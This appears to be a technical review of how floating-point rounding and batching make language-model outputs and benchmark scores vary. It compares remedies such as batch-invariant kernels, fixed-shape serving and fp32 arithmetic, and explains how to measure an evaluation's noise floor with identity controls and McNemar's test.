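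Averaging over more sampled answers narrows the spread in scores between configurations. Yuan and colleagues tested bf16 on AIME'24 in six A100 configurations, and the average scores ranged from 53.1 to 56.9 percent with 16 answers per problem and from 54.2 to 55.2 percent with 64. They attribute most of the remaining spread to limited precision, but ordinary sampling could also produce it. With 16 answers to each of 30 problems, sampling alone can give a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt{0.25/480} \approx 2.3$ points, and the measured standard deviation was 1.7. With 64 answers, fp32 scores varied more than bf16 scores (0.74 against 0.37 points), which rounding can't easily explain.

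### Score gaps between inference engines

An inference engine is a program that loads a model and generates text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines, using the transformers library as a reference, and reported that the choice of engine can shift a score by up to 16.6 percentage points. They used fp16, greedy decoding and a batch size of one on the same type of GPU. If rounding caused the whole gap, it would be by far the largest numerical effect on any benchmark of this size.

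DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5 percent on GSM8K in the reference setup and 61.9 percent in the engine Ollama, but most of this 16.6-point gap has causes other than batching, padding or numerical precision. By default, Ollama penalised tokens that had already appeared, which is harmful in a calculation that has to repeat numbers. It also added a start-of-text token to the prompt. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the token raised it by 7.4. These gains add up to more than the gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

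The engine LMDeploy added the same token, and removing that token raised its score from 73.5 to 78.2 percent. The three remaining engines and the reference already scored between 78.2 and 78.5 percent, a difference of three questions out of 1,319. On this benchmark, rounding and other small differences between the engines account for a few tenths of a point. Nearly all the remaining variation comes from a changed prompt and decoding rule.

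On GPQA, a set of 198 difficult science questions, numerical effects were larger. Turning off the reuse of stored results for a prompt's opening raised Ollama's score for the same model by 3.5 points, or seven questions, and lowered the score of the engine llama.cpp by one question. When two tokens had identical fp16 logits, LMDeploy picked between them arbitrarily. Making it always choose the token with the lower vocabulary number, as the reference does, lowered its score by seven questions. Pape and colleagues found no numerical setting that consistently raised or lowered scores.

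In one case, changing the engine reversed the order of two models. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B scored 2.5 points above the DeepSeek model with the reference but 0.5 points below it with LMDeploy. However, LMDeploy added the start-of-text token only for the DeepSeek model, so the two models did not run under equal conditions. The order matched the reference in the other 19 combinations of engine and benchmark.

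### The case that the effect is minor

Several results suggest that most evaluators can ignore the problem. Pape and colleagues repeated their GSM8K runs with batches of four, and the score changed by at most about half a point within each engine. Batching changes roughly one refusal in 600, according to Kadadekar's corrected rate. In the study by Du and colleagues, only 2 percent of Llama-3.2-3B's GSM8K answers changed between right and wrong when the format changed.

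*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three hosted models on 150 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model calls the right software function with the right arguments. Each model did every task ten times at temperature 0. The outcome changed at least once on one, three or four tasks, depending on the model, or 0.7 to 2.7 percent. The difference in score between two reruns had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.1 points.

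They then reworded the prompts without changing the request, for example by putting neutral labels around it. They report that rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, and conclude that evaluators should use their computing resources to test different wordings rather than to repeat runs.

That ratio is misleading because it compares two different quantities. Chen and colleagues measured rewording by the spread of the changes in single tasks, each of which is −1, 0 or 1, but measured reruns by the spread of the whole score, which is an average over 150 tasks. Averaging over 150 independent tasks reduces a spread by a factor of $\sqrt{150} \approx 12$, so the ratio would be about 12 even if rewording changed only as many outcomes as rerunning.

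Their appendix also gives the spread for single tasks across reruns, which allows a fair comparison:

| Model | Rerun, single tasks | Rewording, single tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 3.7 points | 16 points | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | about 10 points | 10 points | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 11 points | 19 points | 1.7 |

The ratio compares spreads, and the number of changed outcomes grows with the square of the spread, so rewording changed about 20 times as many outcomes as rerunning for the smaller Llama model, about three times as many for Gemini, and about the same number for the larger Llama model. For every model, the average scores for the four wordings were within two points of each other. Faghih and colleagues also found that rewording changed more answers than repetition did, so the direction of the result is plausible. The rest of the argument also holds,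 because reruns changed very few outcomes on this benchmark.

### Length, difficulty and whether the batch changed

The experiments differ in ways that would explain why a few outcomes in a hundred changed on one benchmark and perhaps half changed on another.

Output length is one factor in how much numerical noise changes results. A function call is short, and the list of available functions and arguments leaves the model little choice at most tokens, so few steps are likely to be near-ties. By contrast, the reasoning models in Yuan and colleagues' study write thousands of tokens per problem. A refusal can also be long, but the first few words usually determine whether the model refuses, and a changed token after that can alter only the phrasing.

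Once nearly every text has diverged, extra length can't raise the divergence rate, but it can let two texts differ more. In bf16, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answer to the same AIME'24 problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens over the 12 configurations, compared with about 210 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Pape and colleagues note that greedy decoding can make the DeepSeek model repeat itself, so some of its runs may have looped until they reached the token limit. If so, a rounding error could determine whether the model gave an answer at all. Results from this model, which appears in both studies, may overstate the effect on models that do not loop.

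The difficulty of the questions also matters, and average accuracy only partly measures it. An answer can change only if the model can get that question both right and wrong. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66 percent of the GSM8K problems and its answers changed on 2 percent of them, so it must have been firmly right on most of the problems it solved and firmly wrong on most of the others. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27 percent and its answers changed on 19 percent. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B without the prompt format its developers tuned it for, which may have lowered its confidence in its answers.

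The experiments also differ in whether the batch changed between runs. Yuan and colleagues and Kadadekar changed it deliberately. Pape and colleagues ran each setting with 12 random seeds at a batch size of one, and most of the resulting standard deviations were exactly zero, because greedy decoding ignores the seed and the batch stayed the same. Their runs therefore check whether identical conditions give identical results and don't test the effect of batching. On the vLLM engine, however, GPQA scores for a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 2.6 points across seeds, so a fixed batch size doesn't guarantee repeatable results on every engine.

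The reruns by Chen and colleagues fall between these cases. They used public servers, where other people's requests probably changed the batch between calls, but it is not known how large the batches were or how much they changed. Their rate of 0.7 to 2.7 percent is what a customer would have seen on those servers at that time. If the servers had little traffic then, or if the providers used kernels that seldom change with the batch, the rate could be higher at a busier hour.

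### What users of hosted services cannot see

Someone who runs a model on her own GPU can fix the batch size, padding and number format, then change one of them. A customer of a hosted service can't, because the provider chooses the GPU, engine, kernels and number format, and the batch depends on other customers' requests. The customer chooses the prompt, the temperature and perhaps a random seed. Pape and colleagues add that a provider may replace the model or engine without notice, and that a routing service, which forwards requests to several providers, may send two identical requests to different providers or retry a failed request without notifying the customer.

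Some providers return a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the configuration that handled a request. Chen and colleagues found 11 fingerprints for the smaller Llama model, 8 for the larger one and one for Gemini. Runs with the same fingerprint differed from each other about as much as runs with different fingerprints, or more, in the case of the smaller Llama model. The fingerprint evidently doesn't capture whatever changed the outcomes, which may have been the batch.

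A customer therefore can't run an identity control. If two runs agree, the batches may have had the same shape by chance, and if they differ, the cause may be rounding, a new version of the model or a different route. The customer can measure how much the results vary, but not how much of that variation is numerical. For the same reason, Pape and colleagues recommend that researchers describe results from services with hidden components as dependent on when the test was run.

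Readers of published evaluations often have little information about how the models were run, even when the researchers used their own hardware. Pape and colleagues examined 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models locally. Of the 2,257 that provided no code, only 36 percent named the inference engine.

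## Ways to remove the variation, and what they cost

If batching changes results because it changes the order of addition and the rounding is coarse, then either fixing the order or rounding more finely should stop the variation, so trying either remedy also tests the explanation.

### A fixed order inside each kernel

The most direct remedy is a kernel that adds up a sequence's numbers in the same order whatever batch it is in. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Its matrix multiplication kernel uses a single configuration for every batch size, and its attention kernel splits the earlier tokens into ranges of a fixed size. For a sequence with 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might use four ranges of 250 when the sequence runs alone and two of 500 in a larger batch. With a fixed size of 256, the splits always come after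 tokens 256, 512 and 768. Split-KV is therefore compatible with batch invariance as long as the batch does not affect where the splits fall.

SGLang and vLLM both offer modes that follow this approach. Xin and colleagues tested SGLang's deterministic mode on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K at three levels of load, so that each problem ran in different batches. With standard settings, the text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16, respectively. In deterministic mode, no text changed. This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes by altering the order of addition.

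Another way to fix the order of additions in attention is to give each sequence to a single processor, but this can waste capacity. If a GPU had 100 processors and the batch had 104 sequences, the last four would start only when others had finished, and 96 processors would then be idle. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a pair of kernels that avoids this. The first gives each sequence to one processor and runs as long as there are enough sequences to fill the GPU. The second spreads each leftover sequence over several processors, but adds its numbers in the same order as the first. Both kernels produce the same bits for a given sequence, so the batch can affect which kernel processes the sequence without changing the result.

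For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek's developers replaced NVIDIA's standard library with DeepGEMM and stopped using Split-K in most cases. They call the overhead of their attention method "negligible" and state that their matrix kernels match or beat Split-K in most major cases, but they give no timings with either claim.

### A fixed choice of kernel

Even with fixed-order kernels, results can vary if the server picks a different kernel when the batch changes. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM prevent this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Xin and colleagues argue that this gives up more speed than necessary. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the server can choose among them as long as its choice doesn't depend on the batch.

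The Detent system analyses the code that selects kernels and finds the smallest set of values it must hold constant. For example, standard engines configure the expert layers from the table row closest to the number of tokens in the batch, while Detent always uses the same row. For Qwen3-30B-A3B it fixes nine values, three each for attention, all-reduce and the expert layers. A tuning step, which typically took 10 to 19 minutes per workload, then looks for the fastest permitted values for the expected traffic.

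Xin and colleagues compared the log-probabilities of a request's first 16 output tokens between pairs of runs. In most pairs, the runs differed in the other requests, the request's place in the batch, or how much of its prompt the server had already stored. Standard SGLang failed 9 of 26 comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B and 5 with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Detent failed none, and its median latency per output token averaged about 10 percent higher than that of the standard engines.

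The slowdown is this small only when traffic is predictable. When Xin and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on long documents with values tuned for short chats, one workload took 4.17 times as long as it did with values tuned for it.

### Constant shapes

*CoRun* keeps ordinary kernels, most of which are not batch-invariant, and prevents the batch from changing shape. The server prefills each prompt alone. During decode, it always runs a batch of the same size (256 in the main experiments) and fills empty slots with padding. It also turns off Split-KV during decode and adds results from several GPUs in a fixed order, because a sequence's position in the batch could otherwise affect both operations.

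The developers generated eight tokens for each of 32 prompts, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The tokens and their log-probabilities matched exactly on all three of their large models. Eight tokens are too few to test whether texts diverge, but requiring identical log-probabilities is a much stricter test than requiring identical text. Since the kernels still depended on batch size, the result supports the view that other sequences in a batch affect a prompt's results only by changing the shape of the batch.

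The slowdown depends on how full the batch is. With one active request, 255 of the 256 places hold padding. In a test with one request, *CoRun* became slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode once the padded size exceeded 64. On its main workloads, which filled more places, *CoRun* had 15 to 324 percent higher throughput than that mode.

It was usually slower than standard vLLM, mainly because prompts wait for one another during prefill. On a sample of real traffic, it spent the first 30 seconds on prefill, while standard vLLM finished all its work in 37 seconds and vLLM's batch-invariant mode took 124 seconds.

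### Finer arithmetic

Full fp32 removes most, but not all, of the divergence. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, 24 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's outputs on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench still diverged in fp32 across the 12 configurations. Near-ties narrow enough for fp32 errors to matter are rare, but a reasoning model generates so many tokens that some occur. According to the same paper, full fp32 also doubles memory use and inference time compared with bf16.

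The paper proposes a version that uses less memory, called LayerCast. It stores the weights in bf16 and converts each matrix to fp32 just before using it, so all the arithmetic is in fp32. Yuan and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in six configurations of A100 GPUs. The score on AIME'24 was 13 out of 30 every time, as in full fp32. On MATH500 the standard deviation of the score was 0.11 points, compared with 0.13 in full fp32 and 1.14 in bf16. Fewer than 3.4 percent of texts diverged.

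LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits but does every multiplication in fp32. Its results are stable, which shows that the variation comes from low-precision arithmetic rather than from storing the weights in low precision. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full fp32, but it is probably not much faster because the multiplications are still in fp32.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

*LLM-42* lets the server generate text at full speed and check it later. The server prefills each prompt separately and generates, say, 64 tokens in ordinary, changing batches. It then processes those tokens again in a single pass of fixed shape, which produces a token for each position. The server keeps the generated tokens up to the first mismatch, uses the token from the checking pass there, discards the rest and continues from that point. Because every check has the same shape, it produces the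 same tokens in every run, which makes the final text the same too.

The check also overwrites the cache, where the program stores attention data for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing it. Otherwise, small differences from the fast passes would stay in the cache and could change later tokens, even if all the tokens so far had passed the check.

An experiment by Khan and Kumar R shows how important the cache is. They wanted speculative decoding, with four guessed tokens per pass, to produce the same text as Qwen3-0.6B generating one token per pass. When the top-two gap was 0.375 or less, their program fell back to a single-token pass to choose the token. They set this threshold from the rounding noise on separate prompts.

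| Method | Texts that differ from the reference | Model passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed tokens, no fallback | 61 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Fallback with the existing cache | 58 of 100 | 0.86 |
| Fallback with the last 16 cache entries rebuilt | 19 of 60 | 2.37 |
| Fallback with all generated entries rebuilt | 0 of 100 | 7.24 |

The fallback alone barely helped. Even when the program used the reference text to fall back at exactly the tokens that were wrong, 49 of 100 texts still differed, so the threshold wasn't the problem. The single-token pass had the right shape, but it read a cache that wider passes had written. With teacher forcing, a single-token pass over such a cache changed the top token at 42 of 5,253 positions, and a wide pass over a clean cache changed it at 40. The cached data therefore added about as much noise as the current computation.

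Rebuilding the cache removed every difference but took 7.24 passes per token, compared with one for the reference. Lowering the threshold to 0.125 reduced this to 3.55 passes and still removed every difference. Anyone who needs the reference text can get it with fewer passes by generating one token at a time, so the method is more useful for diagnosing the differences than for removing them.

*LLM-42* has less overhead because its checks only need to be consistent with one another, not to reproduce single-token decoding. Most of the overhead is discarded work, which grows with the number of tokens per check. On Llama-3.1-8B, the server regenerated about 7 percent of tokens with 32-token checks and 46 percent with 256-token checks. Short checks use the GPU inefficiently, so the system combines short stretches from several requests in one pass.

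This approach works best when only some users need repeatable output. When one of eleven requests needed it, the server generated 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 when none did. SGLang's deterministic mode generated about 415 tokens per second, because it slowed down all eleven requests.

LLM-42 can lose its advantage in a benchmark run, where every request needs repeatable output. *CoRun* found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's batch-invariant mode under this condition. *CoRun* also found that the checks rejected 18 percent of the quickly generated tokens for Qwen3-8B and 45 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The rate may be higher for Qwen3-30B-A3B because it is a mixture-of-experts model, where a small numerical change can send a token to a different expert. But the LLM-42 developers had to regenerate only 0.3 percent of tokens in an offline run with Llama-3.1-8B on the same collection of chats.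 The work added by checking evidently depends on the model and the traffic, so a measurement from one setup is a poor predictor for another.

### Training the model to be more decisive

All of these methods change how the program runs the model. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead fine-tuned the model to widen the gap between its top two tokens, so that the same perturbation would cause fewer flips. Divergence fell from 53.8 to 38.1 percent, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

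This supports the idea that narrow gaps turn rounding errors into different texts, but more than two-thirds of the original divergence remained. Fine-tuning is also a poor remedy for evaluation, because it changes the model the researcher wanted to evaluate. The loss in accuracy could easily be larger than the numerical noise in the score.

### Why the reported costs disagree

Published slowdowns for batch-invariant systems range from nearly nothing to a factor of ten. The table lists each one with its hardware and baseline. "Latency" is the time per output token.

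| Remedy | Measured by | Model and hardware | Baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang deterministic mode, older version | *LLM-42* | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 PCIe | Standard SGLang | Throughput 24–36% lower |
| SGLang deterministic mode, newer version | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, one H100 SXM | Standard SGLang | Throughput 14–17% lower |
| SGLang deterministic mode, newer version | Xin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Standard SGLang | Latency 1.59–6.34 times as high |
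| vLLM batch-invariant mode | Xin and colleagues | The same two models, four H100s | Standard vLLM | Latency 2.83–10.3 times as high |
| vLLM batch-invariant mode | *CoRun* | Three large models, GPU not named | Standard vLLM | Throughput up to 74% lower |
| Detent | Xin and colleagues | The same two models, four H100s | Standard SGLang and vLLM | Median latency 1.01–1.22 times as high |
| DeepSeek's two attention kernels | *DeepSeek-V4* | Not stated | Not stated | "Negligible" |
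| Full fp32 | Yuan and colleagues | Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, A100 and L40S | bf16 | Time and memory doubled |

The quality of the kernels explains much of the disagreement. *LLM-42* measured Thinking Machines Lab's matrix kernel at 194 trillion operations per second, while NVIDIA's library reached 527 on the same GPU. The slower kernel doesn't use Split-K or some newer hardware features, but batch invariance doesn't require all of these limitations. Xin and colleagues put DeepGEMM and their own all-reduce kernels into the standard engine, and GPU time per token rose by only 0.6 percent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.8 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. DeepSeek also uses DeepGEMM, so its claim of a small overhead is plausible even without published timings.

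The LLM-42 figures are also older. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast on their version of SGLang as on the version that LLM-42 was built on. On the same collection of chats, deterministic mode reduced throughput by 36 percent in the LLM-42 test and by about 17 percent in the later study, as calculated from that study's ratios. The two tests used different variants of the H100, so software may not account for all of the improvement.

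The largest slowdowns in the table are partly due to queueing. On five multi-GPU setups, a decode step in SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.36 to 2.00 times as long as a standard one. But if requests arrive faster than the slower server can finish them, a queue builds up and the measured latency rises much further. When Xin and colleagues adjusted the load to what each system could handle, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. For a team running a benchmark offline, lost throughput is a better guide to the slowdown than latency under heavy load.

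LLM-42, CoRun and Detent are all alternatives to the built-in deterministic modes, and their developers produced the figures that make those modes look slow. DeepSeek's developers were also describing their own kernels.

### Repeatable results can still be wrong

Batch invariance makes a result repeatable, but no closer to what exact arithmetic would give. Suppose exact arithmetic would put token A ahead of token B by 0.05, but the rounding errors from one order of addition put B ahead. A standard server may choose A in some batches and B in others, while a batch-invariant server that uses this order will choose B every time.

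Khan and Kumar R made every pass after prefill five tokens wide, filling unused places with a filler token. Speculative decoding and plain decoding then gave the same text on all 100 prompts, but both differed from the single-token reference on 66 of them. Fixing the width had made both methods follow the same computational path, which differed from that of a single-token pass. In a test of other widths, passes of two and three tokens gave identical logits, as did passes of four, five and six, but no pass wider than one token matched the single-token pass at any position.

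We also have no better reason to treat the single-token path as correct. In the earlier comparison with an fp32 model, its top token differed from the fp32 model's slightly more often than the padded run's did. We therefore can't tell from the 66 differences which path is more accurate.

Benchmark scores can differ in the same way. In the GSM8K test by Xin and colleagues, Detent running Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 93.48 percent with values tuned for light load and 94.16 percent with values tuned for heavier load. That is a difference of nine problems, even though the system is batch-invariant with either set. Standard SGLang's scores at the three loads differed by at most four problems. A team that used only one set of values would get the same score on every run and never see the nine-problem difference. Gaps this small don't show that one set makes the model more accurate, so the team shouldn't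 read much into its exact score either.

Of these remedies, only higher-precision arithmetic makes the rounding errors smaller. Pythia-70M's loss in bf16 was two nats too high and was identical from run to run, so a batch-invariant bf16 kernel could have left that error unchanged.

The guarantee also applies only within a particular setup. *CoRun* excludes from it any change in GPU type, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share the model. A colleague with different hardware may therefore consistently get a different result. Even on one machine, some 8-bit formats scale the activations by a factor computed from the whole batch. The content of the other sequences then affects the result directly, and fixing the order of addition cannot prevent it. According to Xin and colleagues, batch-invariant serving in such formats needs either a separate scale for each token or a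 fixed scale.

Agreement can matter more than accuracy in reinforcement learning, where one program generates text and another recomputes each token's probability to train the model. Large mismatches between the two programs' probabilities can make training fail. Xin and colleagues repeated a bf16 training recipe known to collapse. With standard software, the model's reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436. When both programs used the same kernels and fixed values, their probabilities matched exactly and the reward reached 0.843. Both runs used bf16, so the comparison suggests that the mismatch caused the collapse, though each result comes from a single run.

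## How to measure the floor

To measure a noise floor, a team runs the same prompts several times, each time changing one setting that should not affect the result, and records how much the reported number changes. It can usually do this with its existing evaluation scripts. The main difficulties are keeping everything else fixed and measuring the same number that the team will report.

### Choosing the quantity and the prompts

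The team should first write down the quantity it plans to report, such as accuracy on 225 questions or the average change in a logit margin when it removes a component. Otherwise, it may measure the floor of a different quantity.

The prompts should come from the evaluation itself, because flip rates depend on the text. Khan and Kumar R found that checking four guessed tokens in one pass changed the top token at 0.7 percent of positions on maths problems, 1.7 percent on a set of mostly science questions, and 1.9 percent on prompts from two other benchmarks. A flip rate measured only on the maths problems would have been less than half that on the others.

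The number of prompts determines how rare an effect the team can detect. If a change affects a share $r$ of items independently, the probability of seeing no changes among $n$ items is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A run of 60 prompts with no changes is compatible with a true change rate of up to about 5 percent. With 225 prompts and no changes, the upper limit falls to about 1.3 percent.

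On a large benchmark, a team can save time by testing only the questions whose results are likely to change. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a model ten times with mild random sampling on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found thousands that it always got right or always got wrong. Leaving those out cut the benchmark almost in half. When they stored the model's attention cache in 8 bits, the remaining questions included 1,662 of the 1,864 whose result changed. Results change more often in such a subset than in the full benchmark, so a team should not report the subset's rate as the benchmark's.

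### The identity control

Before changing any setting, the team runs the same prompts twice with identical settings and compares the outputs. If they match bit for bit, any later difference comes from the setting that changed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty call this control "not optional" because without it they could not attribute a difference to batching.

Results from Kübler and colleagues show how a comparison can mislead when the noise floor hasn't been measured. They repeatedly ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions, with greedy decoding on the vLLM serving program, and compared each later run with the first.

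| Change from the first run | Questions whose result changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None, same command again | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs instead of H100s | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| Transformers library instead of vLLM | 2.76% | +0.08 |

Running the same command again changed 1.31 percent of the results, so the new GPUs may account for only part of the 2.73 percent that changed in the A100 row.

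The repeated command probably gave different results because vLLM doesn't always form the same batches. For a true identity control, the team has to keep the batches the same, for example by sending one prompt at a time or running prepared batches offline. It should also clear any stored results from earlier requests.

If the outputs still differ, the system contains a source of variation that the team hasn't fixed, such as a kernel with atomic adds. The team can try to find and remove that source. Otherwise, the team needs to run each setting several times and check whether results differ more between settings than within one.

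A small control can miss a rare fault. Eltahir and colleagues repeated their batched run on 11 questions and got identical scores. This is good evidence against a fault that affects most scores, but if a fault affected one question in twenty, a check of 11 questions would miss it more than half the time.

### One setting at a time

The team then chooses a reference run, such as each prompt alone in bf16 without extra padding, and changes one setting at a time.

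| Setting to change | What to keep the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Prompts, padded width, number format | Rounding in a different order |
| Neighbouring prompts | Batch size, all lengths, place in the batch | A faulty mask, expert routing or a nondeterministic kernel |
| Padded width | Prompts, batch size, number format | Rounding, or a bug in masks or positions |
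| Number format | Prompts, batch size, padded width | Coarser or finer rounding |

If the team changes several settings together, it can measure their combined effect but not which setting caused it. Eltahir and colleagues' floor, for example, combines batch size with padding. That is reasonable because their main experiments used the same batches. When an experiment compares two groups of prompts, the padding should also match between them.

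Comparing neighbouring prompts should usually give exactly zero, so it works as a check on the software. A team that always evaluates in bf16 doesn't need to include the change to fp32 in its floor, but it still needs the fp32 run to detect errors that repeat in every bf16 run.

A team should test several batch sizes and several text lengths, because some give identical results by accident. Khan and Kumar R compared their reference with five other ways of computing the same logits at 5,253 positions. Each changed the top token at between 37 and 46 positions, and together the five changed it at 71 different positions. Any single comparison would therefore have missed at least a third of those 71.

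### Comparing the same text

For generated text, the team should measure logits with teacher forcing. This means saving the text from the reference run, feeding it to the model under each setting, and recording the logits of the same tokens at every position.

If each run continues from its own output, the two runs soon process different texts. A logit difference at token 80 may then come from the difference in text rather than from rounding.

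Processing a whole text in one pass gives thousands of comparisons, but the input has a different shape from those the model processes when it generates one token at a time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tested one model both ways and found that the 99.9th percentile of the change in the top-two gap was 0.25 in each case. Khan and Kumar R, however, found a larger perturbation with whole texts than with passes of a few tokens. A team that wants to use the faster whole-text method should therefore first compare it with token-by-token processing on a small sample.

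Teacher forcing can't show whether a flipped token changes the final answer, so a team that reports accuracy also needs to run ordinary generation under each setting. The team should use the same token limit in every run and report that limit, because longer outputs have more chances to diverge. When Khan and Kumar R checked four guessed tokens per pass, 32 percent of texts had diverged from the reference by token 64 and 60 percent by token 128.

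### How far noise can lift a rival token

The change in the gap between the top two tokens leaves out the other candidates. Khan and Kumar R use a statistic that covers more of them. Let $a$ be the top token in the run under test. For each token $j$ among that run's 16 highest, let $D_j$ be its logit in the reference run minus its logit in the run under test. The statistic is

$$S = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{j \ne a}\,(D_j - D_a)\Big).$$

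The difference $D_j - D_a$ is how much token $j$'s logit rises relative to $a$'s when the computation switches to the reference path, and $S$ is the largest such rise. If $a$'s logit exceeds each of the others by more than $S$ before the switch, $a$ also has the highest logit of these 16 tokens in the reference run. $S$ doesn't need to be doubled because it already bounds how much another token can gain on $a$.

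This example uses invented logits on the bf16 grid:

| Token | Run under test | Reference run | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.25 | 20.125 | −0.125 |
| B | 20.00 | 20.125 | +0.125 |
| C | 19.50 | 19.75 | +0.25 |

Relative to A, token B rises by 0.25 and token C by 0.375, so $S = 0.375$. B started 0.25 behind A, so the two are now tied. C rises more than B, but it started 0.75 behind A and stays behind.

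The team knows $S$ only after running both computations. To judge later runs without rerunning the reference computation, it needs a bound from a calibration set. Khan and Kumar R measured $S$ at 5,253 positions in the answers to 42 maths problems, again with four guessed tokens per pass. The 99th percentile was 0.375 (three steps of 0.125), the 99.9th was 0.625 and the maximum was 1.375.

On 138 other prompts, $S$ exceeded the 99 percent bound of 0.375 at 99 of 17,178 positions, or 0.58 percent, which is within the 1 percent that the bound allows. The top token changed at 309 positions, and the gap in the run under test was 0.375 or less at all of them. Rechecking every position with a gap up to the bound would therefore have caught every change.

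The new prompts had more than twice as many flips per position as the calibration prompts because they had more narrow gaps, but the bound still held. The rule would have rechecked 6.3 percent of positions in the calibration set, and 11.9 and 14.2 percent in the two new sets. In this experiment, the size of the perturbation generalized to new text much better than the flip rate did.

The value of 0.375 applies to one model, one GPU and passes of up to five tokens. The 99th percentile was 0.5 when the same model processed the whole text in one pass, with or without padding. It was also 0.5 for a larger model from the same family with four guessed tokens per pass. Another team can reuse the method but should calibrate its own bound.

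$S$ can also exceed the bound. At a rate of 0.58 percent, this would happen at about six positions in a 1,000-token answer. Most would be harmless because the leading token is further ahead, but a 99th percentile isn't enough for a team that needs certainty for every token.

### Keeping the difference for every item

For each question or token position, the team should save both answers and the signed difference between the two runs. It can then report the median, 90th percentile, 99th percentile and maximum of the differences, and how many answers changed in each direction.

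The median describes a typical item, but it can be close to zero even when some items move a lot. The high percentiles show how large an individual effect has to be before rounding is an unlikely explanation. The maximum is less reliable because it depends on a single item and tends to grow with the number of items tested. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's fine-tuned models, a single flip at an unusually wide gap of 0.875 meant that a quarter more steps needed checking.

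If the team plans to report an average effect, it also needs the average of the signed differences, because shifts in the same direction don't cancel.

The number of changed answers also does not show how much accuracy changed. In Kübler and colleagues' experiments, an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B changed 8.7 percent of the results but left accuracy almost the same. Storing only the attention cache in 8 bits changed a similar share, 9.0 percent, but lowered accuracy by 0.79 points.

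Flips can be too rare for precise comparisons. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw only 100 to 200 per experiment and warn that differences of 20 to 30 percent between such counts may be due to chance. They relied more on the share of steps with a narrow gap between the top two candidates, since these steps are much more common than flips.

When calculating confidence intervals, a team should resample whole texts or questions instead of single tokens. Tokens in the same answer aren't independent because they share a context, so treating 5,253 positions from 42 answers as separate observations would make the interval too narrow.

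### A worked example with 225 questions

Eltahir and colleagues measured the floor for 225 questions by running eight spans of text at a time instead of one. This moved the option scores by a median of 0.25, changed five or six answers and shifted the number of correct answers by at most three. The number of correct answers also shifted by at most three for another model and another attention kernel.

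This floor needs no adjustment when the team compares two methods, because that comparison contains the rounding errors of two runs, just as the change between two runs of one method does.

Three is not a strict maximum, though. If six answers change and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, the probability of a net shift of at least four is

$$\frac{2\,(6 + 1)}{2^6} \approx 0.22.$$

In about one in five such comparisons, the difference would therefore exceed three questions by chance. A gain of four or five questions is still too close to the noise floor to interpret.

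Suppose a new method answers more of the 225 questions correctly than an old one. The counts below are invented. "Won" means only the new method got the question right, and "lost" means only the old one did.

| Won | Lost | Gain | Larger than the floor of three? | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | No | 0.79 |
| 15 | 6 | 9 | Yes | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 30 | 21 | 9 | Yes | 0.26 |

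A gain of two is within the floor, since changing the batch size could produce it. A gain of nine is well above the floor, but the team still has to ask whether it would appear on a different set of questions.

McNemar's test answers this by using only the questions on which the methods disagree. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. With 15 wins and 6 losses, the test asks how often 21 tosses would give a split at least this uneven:

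$$p = 2\sum_{k=15}^{21}\binom{21}{k}\frac{1}{2^{21}} \approx 0.08.$$

The evidence is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The same gain of nine would be much stronger evidence if it came from 10 wins and 1 loss, and weaker if it came from 30 wins and 21 losses, so the team has to publish the numbers of wins and losses as well as the gain.

The exact calculation matters with so few disagreements. A common approximation divides the gain by $\sqrt{21}$ and treats the result as a normal variable, which gives a p-value just below 0.05. Kübler and colleagues use the exact test, but make it one-sided because they only want to know whether a modified model has become worse. A one-sided test would halve the p-value here to 0.04, but it would be appropriate only if the team had decided before seeing the results to test only for a gain.

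Eltahir and colleagues also report a gain that passes both checks. Their method scored 14.0 points (about 32 questions) higher than an ordinary reading of the whole text, with a 95 percent interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points. The gain is far above the floor, and the sampling of questions is unlikely to explain it.
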